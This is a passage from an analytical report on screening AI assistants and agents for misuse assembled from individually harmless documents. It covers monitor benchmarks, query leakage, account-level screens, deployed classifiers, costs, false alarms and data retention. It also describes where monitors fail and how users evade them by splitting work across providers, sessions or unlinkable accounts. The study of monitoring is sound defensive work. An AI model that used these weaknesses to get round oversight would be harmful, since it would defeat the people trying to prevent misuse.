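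Neither measure depends on when the monitor raises the alarm, so the researchers defined a correct interval for the alarm in each harmful session. It starts when the agent first commits to a harmful step and ends with the action that completes the harmful goal. The table gives results for the divided tasks, with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor.

| What the monitor read and judged | AUC | Recall | First flag in the correct interval |
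|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The full history, for overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The full history, for the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations extracted from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the history reduced the share of harmful sessions the monitor missed from 21.6% to 4.4%. This is good evidence that session-level screening can catch misuse that a narrower screen misses. However, a 10% false-positive rate would be a heavy burden in real traffic, where misuse is much rarer than in the benchmark.

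It is weaker evidence about aggregation, because the monitor that read only the current message already did well. If the hazard had existed only in the combination of messages, that monitor should have scored close to 0.5. The individual messages must have contained clues, perhaps because an agent carrying out one step often refers to earlier ones.

A better test would pair each hazardous session with a copy in which one necessary piece is missing. In the Eastmere case, one session would contain all three notices, and the copy would have an equally ordinary page in place of the freight notice. A monitor that scored items separately could not reliably tell the two sessions apart.

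Even the best monitor raised its first alarm in the correct interval in only about half of the harmful sessions. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the alarm threshold on the same sessions used for evaluation. Choosing it on separate sessions lowered the Gemma monitors' results by about 12 points on average.

Most of the errors were flags raised too early. The researchers inspected 21 of these and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had yet appeared in the session. The strict scoring was partly responsible, since allowing flags up to four messages early raised the results of five monitors by 14 to 27 points. The start of the interval is also uncertain. Language models chose it, and when different models labelled the same 40 sessions, they agreed on the exact message in 67.5% of them.

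An early alarm is better than a late one for preventing harm, but it rests on less evidence. A screen that stopped the supplier after the lease listing, when the chance of closure was 11%, would also stop many people who were just looking for industrial property.

Giving monitors more history does not always help. Pramod and colleagues cite a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better with less information, and the strong result for extracted quotations fits that finding. They also cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several contributions to a software project. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, while one that kept a running record of suspicious signs detected it.

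The benchmark's other main part covers malicious instructions planted in tool results. On this part, the monitor that judged overall intent had an AUC of only 0.521, while the one that judged the agent's current action reached 0.985. The harmful and harmless sessions contained the same planted instructions and differed in whether the agent obeyed them, so a monitor that reacted to alarming text would tend to flag both. Llama Guard had a similar weakness in relying on the request, where one conspicuous sentence outweighed the rest of the evidence.

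Refusals caused a related problem. The researchers made 1,644 copies of harmful sessions, changed so that the agent refused at some point and did nothing harmful afterwards. With most of the ten models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitor that judged intent usually gave the refusal itself a score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10.

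Pramod and colleagues treat these flags as false positives because the agent never carried out the harmful request. An operator tracking an account over time might reasonably disagree, since a refused request is still evidence of what the user wanted. But interrupting the session or sending it to a human reviewer prevents no harm in that session, because the agent has already refused.

### What search queries reveal

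A session-level screen may not need to read the pages if the searches already reveal what the user wants to learn. *MosaicLeaks*, published in May 2026, gives some idea of how much they reveal. A research agent answered chains of questions by consulting a company's private documents and the web. A second model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, received only the web queries, in order, and guessed what the agent was trying to find out.

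When the agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, it made an average of 3.8 web queries per chain, and the reader recovered its aim in 51.1% of runs. Training the agent only to answer better raised the recovery rate to 63.5%, partly because the agent searched more. Adding a penalty for revealing private information lowered the rate to 24.2%. The privacy-trained agent still made more queries than the untrained one, but it named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%.

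In a separate run on 100 chains, Opus 4.7, a stronger reader, recovered the aim in 96.3% of cases before any training and 75.7% after privacy training, compared with 51.3% and 19.0% for StepFun on the same queries. Each model graded its own guesses, and Opus tended to give higher marks, so generous grading may explain some of the gap. Even so, hiding the subject of a search from a capable reader looks difficult. Training protected the underlying facts better. By Opus's count, the share of runs that fully or partly revealed a private fact fell from 52.0% to 14.3%.

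These results suggest that an operator could often work out what an agent is researching from a handful of queries. The supplier's searches about property, jobs and freight in Eastmere would reveal an interest in the town, though not necessarily in a closure. Privacy also conflicts with screening, because an agent that hides its purpose to protect its user's privacy makes misuse harder for the search company to detect. The assistant's own operator is better placed to screen for misuse because it still has the user's request.

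The privacy training required a session-level screen, so the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B on about 21,000 examples to predict whether a list of queries would reveal private facts. Before training on these examples, the screen had an AUC of 0.541 and flagged every list that revealed private facts and nearly every list that did not. Afterwards, it had an AUC of 0.878, a recall of 76.3% and a precision of 62.5%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 19%. The screen had the advantage of being given the private facts it was meant to protect.

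The penalty during training had two parts. One applied when a new batch of queries was revealing by itself. The other measured what the batch added to recent queries:

added leakage = max(0, P(all) − max(P(earlier), 0.5))

P is the screen's estimate of the probability that a list of queries reveals something private. The screen makes this estimate twice, first with all the recent queries and then without the new batch. Suppose these estimates matched the chances of closure in the Eastmere example. If the supplier already had the other two notices, a search that turned up the freight notice would raise the estimate from 38% to 90%, and the penalty would be 0.40. If the same search came first, the estimate would be 13% and there would be no penalty.

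StepFun reported that training with the larger of the two penalties reduced the share of runs that revealed private facts to 6.5%. The share was 15.1% with only the penalty for individual batches and 14.5% with only a penalty for what combinations added. Scoring the history therefore seems to have caught leaks that scoring each batch missed. But the researchers ran each version of the training only once, and the batch penalty already covered some combinations because a batch could contain several queries.

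### Linking separate sessions

An operator must link sessions to screen a supplier who asks about property, jobs and freight on different days. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls screens that do this "stateful defenses", which block a user once the evidence accumulated from their account points to misuse.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways to screen an account. The first judged every session separately. The second selected the 20 messages that most resembled known harmful capabilities and judged them together. The third, Magnet itself, used an expert-written list of the components needed for each kind of harm. A model checked which components the assistant's replies had supplied in each session, and the screen added them to a permanent inventory for that account. Magnet flagged the account once the inventory contained a set fraction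 of the components for any one harm.

The researchers tested these screens on 336 scenarios. If half of them were harmful, which fits the published percentages, the screens raised the following numbers of false alarms among 168 harmless scenarios:

| Screen | Recall | Precision | F1 | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0 | 3 |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8 | 7 |
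| Accumulated components | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0 | 6 |

Linking the sessions made a large difference, but the choice between the two linked screens made little. Magnet caught about five more harmful scenarios than the compressed history. In a test with histories full of repetitive material, Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%, while the compressed history's fell as low as 43%. Adding harmless sessions had little effect on any of the screens.

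Like the database method of Motro, Marks and Jajodia, Magnet counts a component only once, even if it is received twice. Both methods are also limited because somebody must specify in advance what to protect. A version for plant closures would need an expert to list a vacant site, a hiring freeze and the end of freight collections as components. The test covered only online fraud and an improvised incendiary device, and it assumed that each user had one account.

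The permanent inventory might also cause false alarms. Components never expire, so a journalist or estate agent who uses the same account for years could collect every sign of a closure from unrelated work. A developer could let old components expire, but the screen would then miss someone who gathered them slowly.

Screens that learn from examples may not need such a list. In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) built linked sessions from 24 real cyberattack campaigns, along with matched harmless sessions. By design, a judge that read one prompt at a time did little better than chance. Seven detectors trained on activity across a user's sessions reached F1 scores of 88 to 96. Three of them used older, simpler machine-learning methods, so the pattern across sessions was evidently not hard to learn once the training data contained it.

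Mehta and colleagues come closer than the Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark to testing a case in which misuse can't be detected from any single item, but their detectors learned from labelled examples of misuse. A developer worried about a new combination of harmless documents would have no such examples, and would have to hope that patterns from known campaigns also applied to it.

All of these methods require information about which sessions belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines what happens without it, comparing screens that keep no history, screens that pool everyone's history, and screens that pool history only across accounts they can link. A screen that pooled everyone's history would have all three notices even if three colleagues at the supplier each asked one question. But it would also have to distinguish those colleagues from three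 strangers who happened to be interested in Eastmere.

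## Safeguards in deployed systems and what wider screening costs

AI companies already screen requests and replies, and for some models they also screen weeks of an account's history. They have published more about what screening costs than about how much misuse it misses, because nobody can count undetected cases.

### What the companies state

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic described two classifiers for Claude, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow. *Exstill* (2026), a review of how companies screen live traffic, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed for answers by 23.7%.

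Anthropic's newer classifiers read the request and the response together. This helps with a reply such as "yes, probably by July", which means nothing without the question. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic puts the computing overhead at about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

The strictest screening applies to Anthropic's strongest model, which the company releases in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 explains that Claude Fable is open to everyone, with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. When a biology classifier is triggered on Fable, the software passes the request to an Opus model, which is less capable in biology.

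OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select difficult cases for a larger, slower reasoning model to judge. The reasoning model sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by customers' copies of its GPT-6 Astra model for misbehaviour by the model itself, and says this monitoring can stop activity that may be unauthorised. Google DeepMind has also described screening its live traffic.

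Anthropic added a wider screen for its most capable models in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires the company to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, including those of business customers for whom it previously stored nothing. Anthropic's stated reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, extends the argument to tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. This is the aggregation problem applied to users' behaviour, although Anthropic's examples are cyberattacks and espionage rather than people reading harmless pages.

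The table applies these levels to the Eastmere case.

| Level | Screening that companies describe | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Customers allow or block web domains | Three notices on three respectable websites |
| Request | A classifier reads the prompt | A bland question about Harrow's orders |
| Request and response | A classifier reads both together | Advice to find another customer, with no mention of a closure |
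| Account | Software analyses a rolling window of traffic | Questions spread over several months or several providers |

The companies' descriptions mostly cover what users ask and what models write. They give little detail about the pages a search retrieves, so outsiders can't tell whether a deployed classifier would check Harrow's three notices together or only the draft answer.

In one published case, a user linked to Iran had Claude collect and analyse publicly accessible data to recommend American naval targets, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the account. It is unclear whether each item looked harmless by itself, or whether an openly hostile request revealed the user's intent.

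### What outsiders have measured

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compiles figures that independent testers soon produced. Artificial Analysis recorded the system switching to a weaker model on roughly 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

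These numbers don't contradict Anthropic's, because the safeguards affect science questions more than others and the tests contain far more science than ordinary conversation does. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the weaker model could answer in its place, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

Two models can also block similar shares of hazardous material but very different shares of harmless material. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. Even the refusals of toxin sequences were hardly a success, because the task was to help identify hazards.

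None of these outside tests measured recall on real misuse, and none included hazards that arise only when harmless documents are combined. The June figures are also out of date, because Anthropic has since loosened Fable's classifiers.

### The computing cost of rereading

An overhead of 1% may not apply to research agents. For the 2025 classifiers, Anthropic's researchers estimated the overhead from 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, assuming that each classifier read its text once. A research agent builds up a much longer context, and a screen that looks for hazardous combinations of documents may have to read the same pages repeatedly.

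Suppose an agent retrieves forty documents of 5,000 tokens each. A per-document filter reads 200,000 tokens in all. A screen that rereads the whole context after every arrival reads 5,000 tokens, then 10,000, and so on up to 200,000. For n documents of d tokens, the total is

d × n(n + 1) / 2

which here comes to 4.1 million tokens, or 20.5 times as many. Doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples the total.

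The operator can reread less often, or replace earlier documents with summaries. The last row below assumes a 200-token summary of each document.

| What the screen reads | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Each document once | 200,000 |
| The whole context after every document | 4,100,000 |
| The whole context after every fifth document | 900,000 |
| Each new document with summaries of the earlier ones | 356,000 |

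Screening the full context only once, just before the system sends its answer, would take little more than 200,000 tokens. That is enough if the hazard is in the answer. The main reason to screen along the way is that an agent that can also send emails or run programs may do harm before it answers.

Caching makes rereading cheaper without leaving anything out. It stores the results of processing a text so that the model can reuse them when the same text comes up again. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists prices of $10 per million new input tokens and $0.25 per million cached ones. At those prices, 4.1 million new tokens would cost $41. If only 200,000 of them are new and the other 3.9 million are cached, the new tokens cost $2 and the cached ones about 98 cents, excluding any storage charge. Real screens mostly use smaller models, so they should cost much less, but the proportions would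 be similar.

The saving depends on the earlier text staying the same. If the agent's software trims an old page from the start of the context, the screen has to process everything after it again. Caching also doesn't improve accuracy, and classifiers are worse at spotting a harmful passage in a long text than in a short one.

Summaries also reduce accuracy. A reasonable summary of the Eastmere haulier's notice might be "changes to collection rounds from July", which omits Mill Road. There is no reason to keep the address when the notice arrives, because it becomes important only if the lease listing turns up later. It would be safer to keep the original pages and recheck them when the summaries look suspicious, but that would not help here because these summaries would not look suspicious.

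Screening traffic with a cheap classifier first saves the most. Suppose a small classifier costs a fiftieth as much per token as a strong one and passes 2% of the traffic on to it. Together they cost 4% as much as running the strong classifier on all the traffic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier, reports a category and a confidence level so that an operator can block clear cases and send doubtful ones to a larger classifier or to human reviewers.

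However, the strong classifier cannot catch hazardous cases that the first stage lets through. If the first stage catches 90% of hazardous cases and the second catches 95% of those it receives, overall recall is 85.5%. Recall could be close to zero for combinations of harmless documents, because a first stage that reads one item at a time would let all three Eastmere notices through. The first stage would have to read whole contexts to catch them, which removes some of the saving.

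Token prices keep falling. Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% in September 2026, and in November *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a cut in the price of new input from $10 to $8 per million tokens. Lower prices also let agents read more, so screening could remain a similar share of the bill. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI still describes the cost of monitoring Astra's tool use as significant.

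### False alarms when misuse is rare

False flags are a harder problem to fix, because misuse is rare. If ten of a million sessions are hazardous, a screen with 95% recall flags nine or ten of them. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless sessions, so roughly one flag in 10,500 is correct. At a rate of 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 harmless sessions, and about one flag in 106 is correct.

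If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each flag, the first screen would create nearly ten years of full-time work and the second about a month.

Pramod and colleagues left F1 scores out of their benchmark because these depend on how common misuse is in the test. Precision depends on this too. Magnet, an account screen, had a precision of about 95% in a test where roughly half the scenarios were harmful. If it screened a million accounts, ten of them harmful, with the same error rates, it would flag seven or eight of the harmful accounts and about 36,000 harmless ones.

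Anthropic's published error rate of 0.05% is below 0.1%, but it is measured per query rather than per session. If errors were independent, a session of forty harmless queries would have about a 2% chance of at least one refusal. The errors probably cluster, because one biologist's questions resemble one another. Fewer sessions would then be affected, but the same few people would get most of the refusals.

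A second check that dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones would cut the false flags from 100,000 to 1,000 and leave about nine true ones. It would need to use evidence that the first check missed, because two classifiers that both react to the word "toxin" will make many of the same mistakes.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A false alarm on Fable gives the user an answer from a weaker model, which is a nuisance. Suspending the user's account or letting a stranger read their conversations is worse, and would justify requiring a much lower false-positive rate.

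### Retained histories and profiles

Any screen that looks across sessions needs a record of them. For its strongest models, Anthropic bars all employees from reading stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires it to keep the data longer. Flagged material can stay for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

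Anthropic's data retention requirement kept some organizations from using its models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing confidential data with Anthropic would break privacy rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions.

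Anthropic responded in September by letting business customers hold the records themselves. Its software still analyses a rolling 30-day window of traffic, but the logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's encryption keys, and flags go to the customer's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find people to read the alerts, and that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. If a person collected one notice in March and the next in May, no 30-day window would cover both.

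This arrangement suits a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password. It is less obviously useful when the people who run the company are the ones misusing the model, because they would receive the warnings about themselves.

OpenAI has announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which would report only a label for the type of activity, not its content. As of September, neither company had published an independent audit or explained in detail how software can read data that the company says it cannot see. A label such as "possible weapons research" beside a customer's name could also be damaging, even if nobody read the conversation.

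Consumers have less control. The Stack reported that Anthropic would train on consumers' conversations and keep them for five years unless users opted out, and that OpenAI would send some prompts to human reviewers and possibly to the police if it detected a risk of harm.

Screening creates a further privacy problem. To detect that a supplier is piecing together a plant closure, the software has to combine the supplier's searches and infer their purpose. The same software could infer that somebody is ill from searches for low-potassium recipes and parking near a dialysis centre. A short retention period limits how much it can combine. Stored records can also leak, or a court can demand them. During *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted.

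### Blocked research and trusted access

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would be harmless. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it drew the boundary far into safe territory to leave a margin for error. The alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

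In August, Anthropic reported that rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of the reduction is in everyday medical and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the switch, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much more the classifier misses.

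The DeepLearning.AI article lists biology and chemistry among the subjects Fable 5's classifiers covered. Cybersecurity has separate classifiers, and those for Fable 5.1 intervene about 60% less often per session than the earlier ones did. The model is now allowed to look for weaknesses in source code, which defenders need to do. It still hands penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit writing to an Opus model. The system card acknowledges that the classifiers will block some harmless work.

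Anthropic's own tests give a rough estimate of how much stricter safeguards reduce performance. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the difference, though some of it could be chance.

Trusted-access programmes try to restore the blocked abilities to people with a good reason to use them. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop access to Mythos 5.1's biology abilities, and only some American organisations could use the model at its September launch. The company had expanded the programme by November, and runs a separate one for security work. OpenAI has restricted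 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers included the US government and companies protecting critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name.

Vetting lets the operator know who is asking, which is usually unclear from a session alone. A question about toxins from a known pharmaceutical laboratory is less worrying than the same question from a new account, so the operator can set a higher threshold for intervening. But vetting favours people backed by institutions. A doctoral student abroad may have an equally good reason to ask but no organisation able to apply on their behalf. Approval is also weak evidence of what a member will do next year or who is using their password, so the operator still needs some monitoring.

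### Whether the costs are worth bearing

Anthropic justifies broad screening by the size of the possible harm, judging that Fable 5 could give a malicious person biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. It also argues that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so a classifier that ignored ambiguous requests would miss the people it is most important to catch. The company cites a 2026 assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

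As a rough calculation, suppose each false flag costs its user $5 in lost time. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the million sessions cost users about $500,000, or $53,000 for each true flag. At 0.1%, a true flag costs about $530. If stopping a hazardous session had one chance in ten thousand of preventing $10 billion of damage, it would be worth $1 million on average, well above the cost at either rate. Preventing the leak of a plant closure might justify the cost at 0.1%, but probably not at 10%.

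The case against wider screening begins with the $5 loss. For a scientist working on a treatment, the loss may be months of slower work, which eventually affects patients too. Anthropic itself gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier can't easily tell such a project from a dangerous one by its vocabulary. Legitimate and harmful questions overlap a great deal in biology, so the unavoidable loss that theory predicts could be large.

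The company that deploys a classifier also writes its rules, sets its threshold and measures its results. It can publish the share of harmless queries it refuses because it has plenty of them to count. The benefit is harder to check, because tests on synthetic attacks do not show what share of real misuse the classifier catches. No company has published even a synthetic test result for hazards assembled from harmless pages.

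The balance therefore differs by subject. For a few weapons-related topics, a high rate of false alarms is defensible if flagged users still get an answer from a weaker model and legitimate researchers can get access quickly. For ordinary commercial secrets, keeping everyone's search history would be disproportionate. In both cases, much depends on the one-in-ten-thousand figure, the chance that stopping a session prevents the harm, because a blocked user may go elsewhere.

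### Work that no single provider can see

A person can split the Eastmere questions among three companies so that no company has more than one notice in its records. They could then use an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company's screen runs, to combine the notices. They could also read the three web pages directly.

Even one provider may not see everything that happens on its own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks. An account screen would have attributed their requests to the company. Fake accounts can spread one user's work across many names, and Anthropic says that people trying to copy its models use thousands of them. A provider can also leave some conversations unscreened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats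 with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its biological classifiers did not cover these conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

With one exception, the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards may have deterred people or stopped them early. People may also have moved to models with fewer restrictions. Fable was available for only the last few months of the period the report covers, which may also have reduced the number of cases involving it.

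Defenders of screening reply that it can be useful even if some people get around it, because it slows them down and makes them work harder. Judge Warren reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article. Dividing the work among providers also takes some skill. The user has to know which pieces to ask for before knowing what they add up to, and has to put them together without the best models. Many of the people an assistant would help most are the least able to do this.

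Some evidence about the size of the delay comes from Anthropic's latest system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The card describes an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 for demanding technical projects, one of them on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. Of the 32 participants in the two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so participants saved time but did not produce a workable plan.

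A blocked user would probably lose less than 15 days. The estimate for Opus 5.5, a weaker model, was 8.4 days saved, which suggests that a user whom the safeguards switched to such a model would still save a good deal of time. The exercise also measured all kinds of help, not just help with combining documents.

The value of a delay depends on how long the secret has to last. Harrow's closure stops being a secret when the board announces it, so a screen that delays the supplier by three weeks may protect the secret completely. A technical hazard has no such date, so delaying someone helps only if they give up or somebody notices them in the meantime. There are no good figures for how often either happens.
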